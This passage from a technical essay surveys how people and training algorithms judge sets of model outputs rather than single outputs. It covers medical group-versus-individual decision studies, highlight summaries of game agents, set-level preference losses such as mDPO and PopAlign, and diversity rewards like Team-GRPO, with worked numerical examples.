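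A chatbot's policy is like a gamble because some of its answers are good and others bad. A rater who dislikes an erratic chatbot when thinking about one answer might accept it when thinking about a hundred. Set comparisons would then measure a different preference from single comparisons. Collecting more verdicts would reduce random error but not this difference, so the developer would have to decide which preference the chatbot should satisfy.

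Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) found that physicians and students often decided differently about one patient than about a group of similar patients. In one scenario, students were more likely to recommend a risky but on balance beneficial treatment for a blood condition when they considered one woman than when they considered many. This is the opposite of the usual pattern with bets, which people tend to find more attractive when they are repeated many times.

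Redelmeier and Tversky's finding hasn't held up well. Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, gave the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied whether people considered one patient or a group, whether the risks appeared as probabilities or frequencies, and how the possible answers were worded. None of these changes significantly affected how strongly people recommended the treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw the revised wording were more likely to recommend treatment for the group than for one patient, the reverse of the original finding. The number of patients explained about 4% of the variation in answers in Redelmeier and Tversky's study, but less than 0.4% when Dekay and colleagues repeated it exactly.

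The original study also confounded the number of patients with the way risk was expressed, because it described risks to one patient as probabilities and risks to a group as frequencies. A later experiment separated the two. 69 doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. Each vaccine prevented some flu but occasionally caused a reaction twice as bad as flu. The table gives the average rank of the no-vaccine option, where 10 is worst.

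| | Risks as percentages | Risks as numbers of people |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 8.40 | 8.39 |
| 1,000 patients | 7.54 | 8.79 |

The number of patients made no significant difference in either column. The format mattered for people who considered 1,000 patients, although the evidence that it mattered more for them than for the others was weak. A set of outputs shows risks as frequencies whether or not the developer intends it, since the rater sees, for example, that two out of eight answers are harmful.

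When asked how the no-vaccine option would look from the other perspective, 73% of the undergraduates said it would look better or worse. Most of those who had considered one patient thought vaccines would seem more attractive for 1,000, but the actual rankings showed no such shift. Raters' predictions about their own judgments may therefore be wrong, so a developer who wants to know whether they judge sets by a different standard should have them do both tasks.

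One plausible reason bets and patients differ is that a gambler's wins make up for the same gambler's losses, while ten extra years for one patient do not make up for two lost years for another. Later work by Redelmeier and Tversky fits this explanation, since physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for knee pain when they imagined giving it repeatedly to the same patient.

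If a chatbot writes eight proposals, how raters should judge the set depends on whether one planner will read all eight or eight planners will get one each. The instructions for a set comparison should therefore say who will receive the answers.

The people in these experiments read the odds rather than estimating them from cases. The results therefore concern people's standards and leave open how accurately anyone can judge a policy from examples of what it does.

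### Choosing the better player from five clips

Game-playing agents are convenient for testing that accuracy because their average scores provide a right answer. Watching whole games takes a long time, however, and most of what happens is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that picks out the important moments. It defines the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

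Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect from then on if it takes action a in state s. If a Pac-Man agent next to a ghost estimates that it will collect 300 more points by fleeing but 20 by moving closer, the importance of that state is the difference, 280. In an empty corridor, where it estimates 300 points for one direction and 290 for the other, the importance is only 10.

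A program ran 50 simulated games for each Pac-Man agent and kept the five most important moments, each with enough surrounding play to make a 40-step clip. Participants watched summaries of agents of different skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent from these highlights than from five random clips or from the first five clips, which imitate what a person would see by watching an agent until time ran out. A second version of the program, which made new clips compete with the most similar clip already chosen, gave a more varied summary and improved people's choices further.

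The random clips were the representative sample, and they helped people less. Two competent agents may act alike most of the time. If they differ in 5% of situations, five random clips have only a 23% chance of showing at least one of those situations. Showing more random clips would help, but well-chosen clips take less of the viewer's time.

Newer methods are still commonly compared with highlights. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on summarising policies in text, uses them as the baseline in its user study. Other researchers have tried selecting different kinds of moments. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with eight types of summary, most made of clips about five seconds long. The researchers removed the points, lives and remaining moves from the screen so that viewers had to judge the behaviour itself.

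### When both agents are fairly good

Highlights worked less well when the agents were closer in skill. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) tested 74 online workers on agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. A second agent, with poorer perception of oncoming cars, averaged 55,000, and a third, with half as much training, averaged 50,000.

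Some of the workers saw a separate highlights video for each agent, again with five clips, and could pause and replay it as often as they liked. They earned a bonus for each correct choice but still often failed to identify the better agent. In one of the best agent's five clips, the frog hopped back and forth between logs. In written comments, people complained that it seemed "very indecisive" while the weaker agent "seems to have a plan". This one odd clip may have outweighed a twofold difference in average score, much as one extreme member can dominate people's impression of a group.

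The other workers saw clips of disagreements. To make these, the program follows one agent through the game and keeps asking what the other would do. When the second agent would act differently, the program lets it go its own way for a few steps and compares where the two end up. Each agent rates both final positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the importance of the disagreement is

|V(first agent's final position) − V(second agent's final position)|,

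where V is the sum of the two agents' ratings. If they rate one position 0.9 and 0.8 and the other 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5, or 1.2. If the agents pass a car on different sides and end up equally well placed, it is close to zero.

People who saw the disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. This supports giving both chatbots the same prompt and showing their answers together, but the experiment changed several things at once. The disagreement clips showed both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, and were selected by a different rule. Amitai and Amir also showed two disagreement videos for every pair, one following each agent, so people saw ten clips of each agent instead of five, which may explain part of the improvement.

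The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their choices, although one group was much less accurate. If raters of chatbots are similar, a developer can't identify unreliable judgments about sets of outputs by asking raters how confident they are.

In a second experiment, 45 people watched cars on a simulated motorway and judged which of two agents cared more about something, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips worked significantly better than highlights in only one comparison, and mostly by luck, because all five highlights of an agent that had learned to keep its distance happened to show it in the bottom lane, which its rival had learned to prefer. A viewer could see all five correctly and still get the wrong impression of the policy. Disagreement clips could also mislead people. In some of them, one agent had an empty lane ahead and drove faster,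 which made it look less careful about distance than it was.

### What selected examples leave out

Amir and Amir point out that sports scouts also judge players from highlights, but scouting videos often show only successes. Their program keeps important moments whether the agent does well or badly, though it still doesn't show typical behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that measures of importance tend to pick out extremes, where the agent risks doing far worse than it could, and describes this as useful when the stakes are high.

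Suppose 5% of questions about transport concern safety. Chatbot A scores 8 on ordinary questions and 2 on safety questions, while chatbot B scores 7 and 6.

| Answers the rater sees | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 8 | 7 |
| Safety questions only | 2 | 6 |
| True average | 7.7 | 6.95 |

A rater who sees five random answers from each chatbot will usually see no safety questions and prefer A, while a rater who sees only the most important answers will prefer B. Both judge their sets correctly. The first verdict matches the average, but the second may matter more to a city that could be sued. To keep both kinds of information, a developer can collect separate verdicts on ordinary and safety questions, then decide how much each should count. If the verdicts are scores, weighting ordinary questions by 95% and safety questions by 5% recovers the true averages.

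Showing only disagreements does less damage to the average than it might seem to. When two answers to a prompt are equally good, that prompt adds nothing to the difference between the chatbots. The difference in average quality is therefore

share of prompts where the answers differ in quality × average difference on those prompts.

A random selection of these prompts makes the gap look larger than it is, but on average it favours the better chatbot. Selecting the biggest disagreements can favour the worse one. Suppose A and B do equally well on 90 of 100 prompts, A is better by 2 points on eight, and B is better by 5 points on the other two. A is ahead by 6 points in total. But the five largest disagreements include both of B's wins and only three of A's, so a rater who averaged those five perfectly would choose B.

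Selection by a program also depends on what the program can recognise. An agent that does not detect a danger may give all its actions similar values, and the formula for importance will then leave out the moment a viewer most needs to see. Similarly, if a chatbot developer used a reward model to select revealing answers, and the model gave a dangerous answer and a safe one the same score, the rater would probably never see that pair.

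### From one question to the next

A person who informally tries out two chatbots also works from a few selected examples, because they choose the prompts. Even if they average those answers correctly, they still have to guess how each chatbot will handle other questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) told participants whether one question had been answered correctly, then asked them how likely a correct answer to another question was. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task from two large collections of test questions. The judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them, so the researchers could estimate which questions people would choose to give a model and how well various models would do on them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could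 do worse than weaker ones.

For example, suppose a strong model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a weak one answers 70. The strong model's user, impressed by its early successes, relies on it for all 100. The weak model's user has seen it fail and relies on it for only the 60 easiest, of which it gets 58 right. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the strong model scores 80 and the weak one 56. If a mistake loses ten points, the strong model scores -10 and the weak one 38.

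These results come from models far behind today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so misplaced trust does less damage, but users who see fewer mistakes also have less reason to check. Higher benchmark scores don't show whether people now predict models' failures better.

Set comparisons can reduce the amount of guessing if the sets cover many prompts. Let Vₚ be the variance, from prompt to prompt, in the quality gap between two chatbots, and let Vₐ be the variance that chance adds when each chatbot answers a prompt once. With P prompts and m answers per chatbot to each prompt, the variance of the measured gap is

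Vₚ/P + Vₐ/(P × m).

If both variances equal 1, eight answers to a single prompt give 1 + 1/8, or 1.125. One answer to each of eight prompts gives 1/8 + 1/8, or 0.25, for the same amount of reading. The planner who wants to know which chatbot is better at transport in general should therefore ask eight different questions. Asking the same question eight times is better for finding out how much a chatbot's answers to that question vary. Answers to different questions may be harder to compare, though, because the rater has to allow for some questions being more difficult than others. If both chatbots get the same eight questions, the rater doesn't have to allow for differences in difficulty between the two sets.

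### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have measured how the size of a set of language-model answers affects how accurately people judge its average quality. The Frogger study had a known right answer but always used five clips per video. The comparison of short-story sets had no scores for individual stories to check the verdicts against. Studies of pictures varied the set size but had people judge variety rather than average quality.

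Part of the reason may be the amount of reading required. In the earlier bell-curve example with sets of nine, perfect averaging beat separate pair votes by only four percentage points. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 2,000 verdicts for each method. Two sets of nine 200-word answers take about 15 minutes to read, so each method would require about 500 hours of reading.

A test could be much smaller if one policy's outputs varied greatly in quality. With the policy that is brilliant one time in ten, a rater who uses all 16 outputs in each set usually picks the better policy, while a rater who uses only four usually picks the worse one. A few dozen verdicts on fresh sets would distinguish these two kinds of rater, provided the same people had also scored the answers individually, so that the experimenter knew which policy they should prefer.

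## Training a model on set comparisons

After a rater chooses between two sets, the simplest training methods make every output in the winning set more likely and every output in the losing set less likely. Experiments suggest that this can make a model's outputs more varied and better balanced. But in those experiments, the researchers built the winning sets by rule or generated them with a stronger model, so the results don't show what would happen if people chose the winners.

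### From a pair of outputs to a pair of sets

Wang and colleagues start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a fact about the usual RLHF objective, which rewards good outputs and penalises drift from the starting model. For the policy that best meets this objective, the reward of an output y to a prompt x is

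r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the program subtracts one reward from another. Write u(y) for the logarithm of the ratio, log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. If a rater prefers output a to output b, putting these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

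loss = −log σ(β[u(a) − u(b)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The σ term is the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice, and training adjusts the model to raise it.

For a winning set W and a losing set L of k outputs each, Wang and colleagues follow the same steps with the probability of a whole set. If the outputs are independent draws, this is the product of their probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. They take the kth root so that larger sets don't count for more, which turns the sum into a mean:

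loss = −log σ(β[mean of u over W − mean of u over L]).

Suppose β is 1 and the planner has preferred one set of two answers to another. Training has already changed how likely the model is to give two of these four answers.

| Answer | π / π₀ | u |
|---|---|---|
| Winning set, answer 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Winning set, answer 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Losing set, answer 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Losing set, answer 2 | 1 | 0 |

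The means are 0.35 and −0.35, so the difference is 0.69. The formula gives the planner's choice a probability of two-thirds, and the loss is 0.41, down from 0.69 before training.

Wang and colleagues call this method mDPO. They also adapt a related method, IPO, which replaces −log σ with the squared distance between the difference in u and a fixed target, 1/(2τ). The set version, mIPO, again uses means.

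### One verdict for every member

In the example, a small increase in u for either winning answer, or a small decrease for either losing answer, reduces the loss at the same rate, β(1 − ⅔)/k, or one-sixth. The planner may have preferred the first set because of one excellent answer, but the loss pushes both answers in that set up equally. It also pushes down any good answer in the losing set as hard as the bad answer that made the set lose. Working out which outputs made a set win or lose is called credit assignment.

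The problem grows with set size. Suppose both sets come from the same policy, quality follows a bell curve, and the planner averages perfectly. An answer one standard deviation better than average loses 16% of single comparisons. In sets of eight, it ends up in the losing set 40% of the time, because the other 15 answers mostly decide the result. Good answers still end up in the winning set more often than not, so the mistakes average out over many comparisons. But one verdict on all 16 answers gives at most one bit of information, while judging them as eight separate pairs gives up to eight bits.

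Newer methods that train on groups of outputs can reduce the problem by labelling each output individually. *GroupDPO* (2026) uses groups of good and bad answers, which a program can sort individually in tasks such as mathematics. A good answer is then never labelled bad because of the others in its group, but this is sample-level feedback. *DGPO* (2026) keeps groups but replaces the plain mean with a log-sum-exp, a formula that gives higher-scoring members more weight. In its simplest form, two members with scores of 0 and 2 would get 12% and 88% of the weight. The model computes these scores, so the extra weight may not go to the answer that impressed the rater.

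### What an average over members can't express

Under this loss, a set's value is the average of its members' values, so a mix of men and women can't have a higher value than both an all-male set and an all-female one. A reward model that scores one picture at a time has the same limit.

Training can still improve the balance when the model starts out skewed. Suppose every winning set has five men and five women, and every losing set has nine men and one woman. If r(w) is the value of a picture of a woman and r(m) that of a man, the difference between the two sets' averages is

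[0.5 r(w) + 0.5 r(m)] − [0.1 r(w) + 0.9 r(m)] = 0.4[r(w) − r(m)].

Making women more likely reduces the loss, and at first this is also what the rater wants. But the loss keeps falling after the model reaches an even split, and with nothing else to stop it, training would continue until the model drew almost only women. Collecting new comparisons on the current model's pictures would prevent this, because sets with too few men would start to lose. Adding a term that rewards imitating the winning sets would also help. mIPO stops at its target, but the target depends on τ rather than on anyone's view of balance.

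The assumption of independent draws causes another mismatch. A set of five stories with one in each of five genres is a deliberate selection. A model that has learned to choose each genre 20% of the time will produce such a set only about 4% of the time, because it writes each story independently. Training on sets can change how often each kind of output appears, but it can't make each output depend on the others.

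### Results with constructed sets

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3-8B, a small language model, to pick random whole numbers from a given range. Before this training, the model strongly favoured 7. They generated about 3,000 pairs of sets of numbers and labelled the evenly spread sets as the winners. On 100 test prompts, mIPO spread its numbers more evenly than ordinary IPO 95% of the time, and mDPO beat DPO 80% of the time. All four methods beat plain imitation at least 98% of the time. The researchers had to add a term that rewarded imitation because the models otherwise gave numbers outside the range.

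The single-pair methods likely worked at all because their pairs came from sets that already had labels. A number that is too common in losing sets will also be the loser in many single pairs, which gave these baselines information about balance. Ordinary sample-level feedback would lack that information, because a person who saw only a 3 and a 5 would have no reason to prefer either.

In the image experiment, the winning set for each occupation had six pictures, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The losing pictures came from the unmodified generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each score below is the chance that two randomly drawn pictures differ, averaged over occupations that the researchers kept out of training.

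| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Imitation of the winning pictures | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO (single pairs) | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO (sets of six) | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating balanced pictures, and the set comparison added a little more. An even split between men and women would score 0.5. A generator would score about 0.11 if it drew the rarer gender 6% of the time and about 0.35 if it did so 23% of the time, so mDPO was still far from balanced.

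In the story experiment, Llama 3-8B wrote the winning sets, with instructions to use five different genres. The older Llama 2-7B wrote the losing sets without instructions about genre. GPT-4o judged the trained models' stories. In the table, a genre score of 0 means all five genres were equally common.

| Training | Set size | Quality (out of 14) | Unevenness of genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 10.57 | 0.170 |
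| mDPO | 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 |
| mDPO | 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 |
| IPO | 1 | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| mIPO | 3 | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| mIPO | 5 | 10.81 | 0.050 |

Both set methods beat their single-pair versions on both measures, but sets of five weren't always better than sets of three. The winning sets differed from the losing ones in both authorship and genre, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned to write better, to vary their outputs more, or both.

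The last experiment tested training on sets when some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues generated five answers per prompt with Llama 3-70B and five with the smaller Llama 3-8B, and always labelled the larger model's answers as the winners. Some of these labels are wrong, because the larger model's answers are better only on average. With these labels, training on sets beat training on single pairs. When GPT-4o instead labelled a fifth of the data, to imitate labels without errors, sets had no clear advantage.

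This result provides little evidence about human raters. The larger model's set was automatically labeled the winner, so making the sets bigger made the labels more reliable. When people judge the sets, bigger sets also make their job harder, and the labels could get worse.

### PopAlign

In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) developed a similar method for image generators. They found that Stable Diffusion XL drew only six women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers. Showing raters random sets from such a model would be almost useless, because nearly every set would be equally unbalanced.

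They therefore built the winning sets by adding words to the prompt, such as "female engineer" or "Asian male engineer", and used the original prompt for the losing sets. A face detector and a classifier removed pictures of people whose gender or race didn't match the prompt or wasn't clear, including many astronauts in helmets. No human rater compared sets at this stage.

Li and colleagues begin with a set loss much like mDPO's, then use an inequality to replace it with one that handles a single picture at a time. For each picture y, training tries to increase

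log σ(γβ′[u(y) − μ]),

where γ is +1 if the picture came from a winning set and −1 if it came from a losing one, β′ is a rescaled β, and μ is the average of u over the current batch. This makes the credit problem easy to see. A portrait of a male doctor counts as good if it came from a winning set and bad if it came from a losing set, even if the two portraits are almost identical. The balance improves because more of the men come from losing sets.

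The researchers tested the model on 100 new prompts, with 100 pictures for each. The gender and race scores measure the distance from the ideal mix, so lower is better.

| Model | Gender | Race | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 |
| Imitation of winning pictures | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 |

If the ideal is an even split, a gender score of 0.417 corresponds to about 80% of one gender, and 0.184 to about 63%. A stronger penalty for drift preserved picture quality but left more of the imbalance.

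People did compare sets in the final evaluation. Three crowd workers saw two rows of five pictures and chose which row was more diverse and fair and which had better pictures, or called a tie on either question. They generally preferred PopAlign for fairness and found quality about equal. The instructions on the form were to consider colour and subject matter as well as race and gender, so it isn't clear which kind of variety they judged.

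Li and colleagues also proposed a way to build winning sets with human help, but did not test it because of the cost. A program would replace one randomly chosen picture in a set, and a judge would keep the change if it made the set fairer. They would repeat this until the set was balanced. This would largely solve the credit problem, because the two sets would differ by only one picture. It would also be easier for the judge than comparing two unrelated sets.

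### Testing small changes to the whole model

Zhang and Ying's algorithms, ZPG and Sign-SZPO, test small random changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so avoid dividing credit among outputs. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they don't calculate the slope of the objective.

ZPG's raters see one output from each version of the model, never a set. In the theory behind Sign-SZPO, Zhang and Ying do have the rater see a batch from each model and say which is better. If most verdicts favour the altered copy, the program moves the parameters in the direction of the random change, and otherwise it moves them the opposite way:

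new parameters = old parameters ± α × random change,

where α is the step size.

The rule doesn't assign credit or blame to individual outputs, and it doesn't require a set's value to be an average. A developer could in principle ask raters which set is more varied and use the answer in the same way. Zhang and Ying's proofs cover only average reward, so they don't guarantee that this would work.

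The drawback is that each step tests only one random direction. With a million parameters, a random direction is almost at right angles to the most useful one (the absolute cosine of the angle between them averages about 0.0008). In the theory of Sign-SZPO, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The simulated robots in the experiments used small networks with two layers of 64 units, while language models have billions of parameters. ZPG has a variant that alters only some of the parameters at a time, but its theoretical guarantee is no better.

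The two models also have to differ enough for people to notice. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, had people rank pictures that Stable Diffusion made from slightly altered starting points. They recommend small alterations for accuracy, but not so small that people can't tell the pictures apart. The problem is worse for sets, because the variation within each set can hide a small difference in average quality. If the two models' averages differ by 0.05 standard deviations, even a perfect rater who compares sets of eight will choose the better model only 54% of the time.

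### Leaving the judgement of variety to a program

Many recent methods reward variety without asking anyone to judge it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs in meaning from the other answers to the same prompt. Models trained this way on 10,000 prompts produced higher-quality and more varied answers than the alternatives the researchers tested.

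A variety reward can also fail because the training algorithm cancels much of it, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show for GRPO in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own. If a group has two answers and both get the same bonus for differing from each other, the subtraction removes the bonus completely. Groups of four keep a third of the bonus's proper weight, groups of eight keep three-sevenths, and no group size keeps as much as half.

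Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its contribution to the group:

credit = K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without this answer),

where K is the number of answers. Suppose three of the planner's four proposals recommend more buses and one recommends bike lanes. All four are equally good, and the reward for each is the share of the other proposals that differ from it. The group's average is 0.5. Without the bike lanes, it would be 0, and without one of the bus proposals, it would be two-thirds. The bike lanes therefore get a credit of +2 and each bus proposal gets −⅔. If a rater had rejected this set as a whole, mDPO would have pushed all four proposals down equally.

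Gao and colleagues tested both algorithms with groups of two and a reward like DARLING's. They drew ten answers to each of 400 prompts and counted how many were really different.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Quality of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.56 | 8.51 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. A developer who looked only at single answers would still have chosen GRPO.

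In another test, the models had to match how people in various countries had answered survey questions. GRPO with groups of two increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model nearly always gave the most common answer. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08. The desired mix of answers came from the surveys, so nobody had to judge whether a set was balanced.

Team-GRPO's way of assigning credit would take human raters a lot of work. A program that measures distances can rescore the set with each answer removed in turn, using almost no compute. A person would have to score the full set of eight answers and then eight sets of seven, and notice the small difference each removal made.

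A model trained on an automatic measure can learn to score well on it without becoming more varied in ways people care about. Human set comparisons could check for this, but AI models have started to replace people there too. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used GPT-4o instead of human judges to decide which of two sets of ten answers was more varied. The researchers randomised the order of the sets, which matters because GPT-4o has strongly favoured the second set in similar comparisons. Randomising stops this bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't make the individual verdicts accurate.

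### How a rater's errors would reach the model

No study seems to have trained a model on people's comparisons of sets and checked which of the raters' errors the model learned. The effects described here are therefore inferred from the biases people show when they average other things.

Suppose one policy scores 8 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time, and is compared with a policy that always scores 7.4. Another scores 5 nine times in ten and 10 the tenth time, and is compared with a policy that always scores 6. Each has a lower average than the steady policy it is compared with. The biased rater gives each 0 half the normal weight and each 10 three times the normal weight. These weights are again only illustrations.

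| Policy | True average | Average of steady rival | Wins with equal weights | Wins with biased rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional failures | 7.2 | 7.4 | 43% | 81% |
| Occasional showpieces | 5.5 | 6.0 | 19% | 57% |

The figures are for sets of eight. In both cases, the bias makes the worse policy win most comparisons, so training would move the model towards that policy.

The effect on individual outputs depends on the loss. With equal weights, a set loses if it contains even one failure, so mDPO pushes down the probability of every failure. When failures get half their proper weight, sets with one failure win, and about 48% of all failures are in winning sets. The upward and downward pushes on failures almost cancel, so training does very little to remove them.

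Showpieces are good answers, so making them more likely does no harm in itself, but the model would also be rewarded for mediocre answers that appear beside them. With equal weights, 15% of the mediocre answers are in winning sets, but with the biased rater this rises to 52%. An answer that was striking but not good could also lead to the mediocre answers beside it being rewarded.

The robustness to wrong labels that Wang and colleagues found may not extend to raters who underweight failures, because those raters make the same kind of mistake every time. The wrong labels in the study came from chance variation in the answers, which larger sets average out.

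Order effects are less dangerous for training, because a model can't learn to exploit an answer's position if the developer shuffles the answers. But a model could still learn to write striking answers, because how striking an answer is depends on its content.
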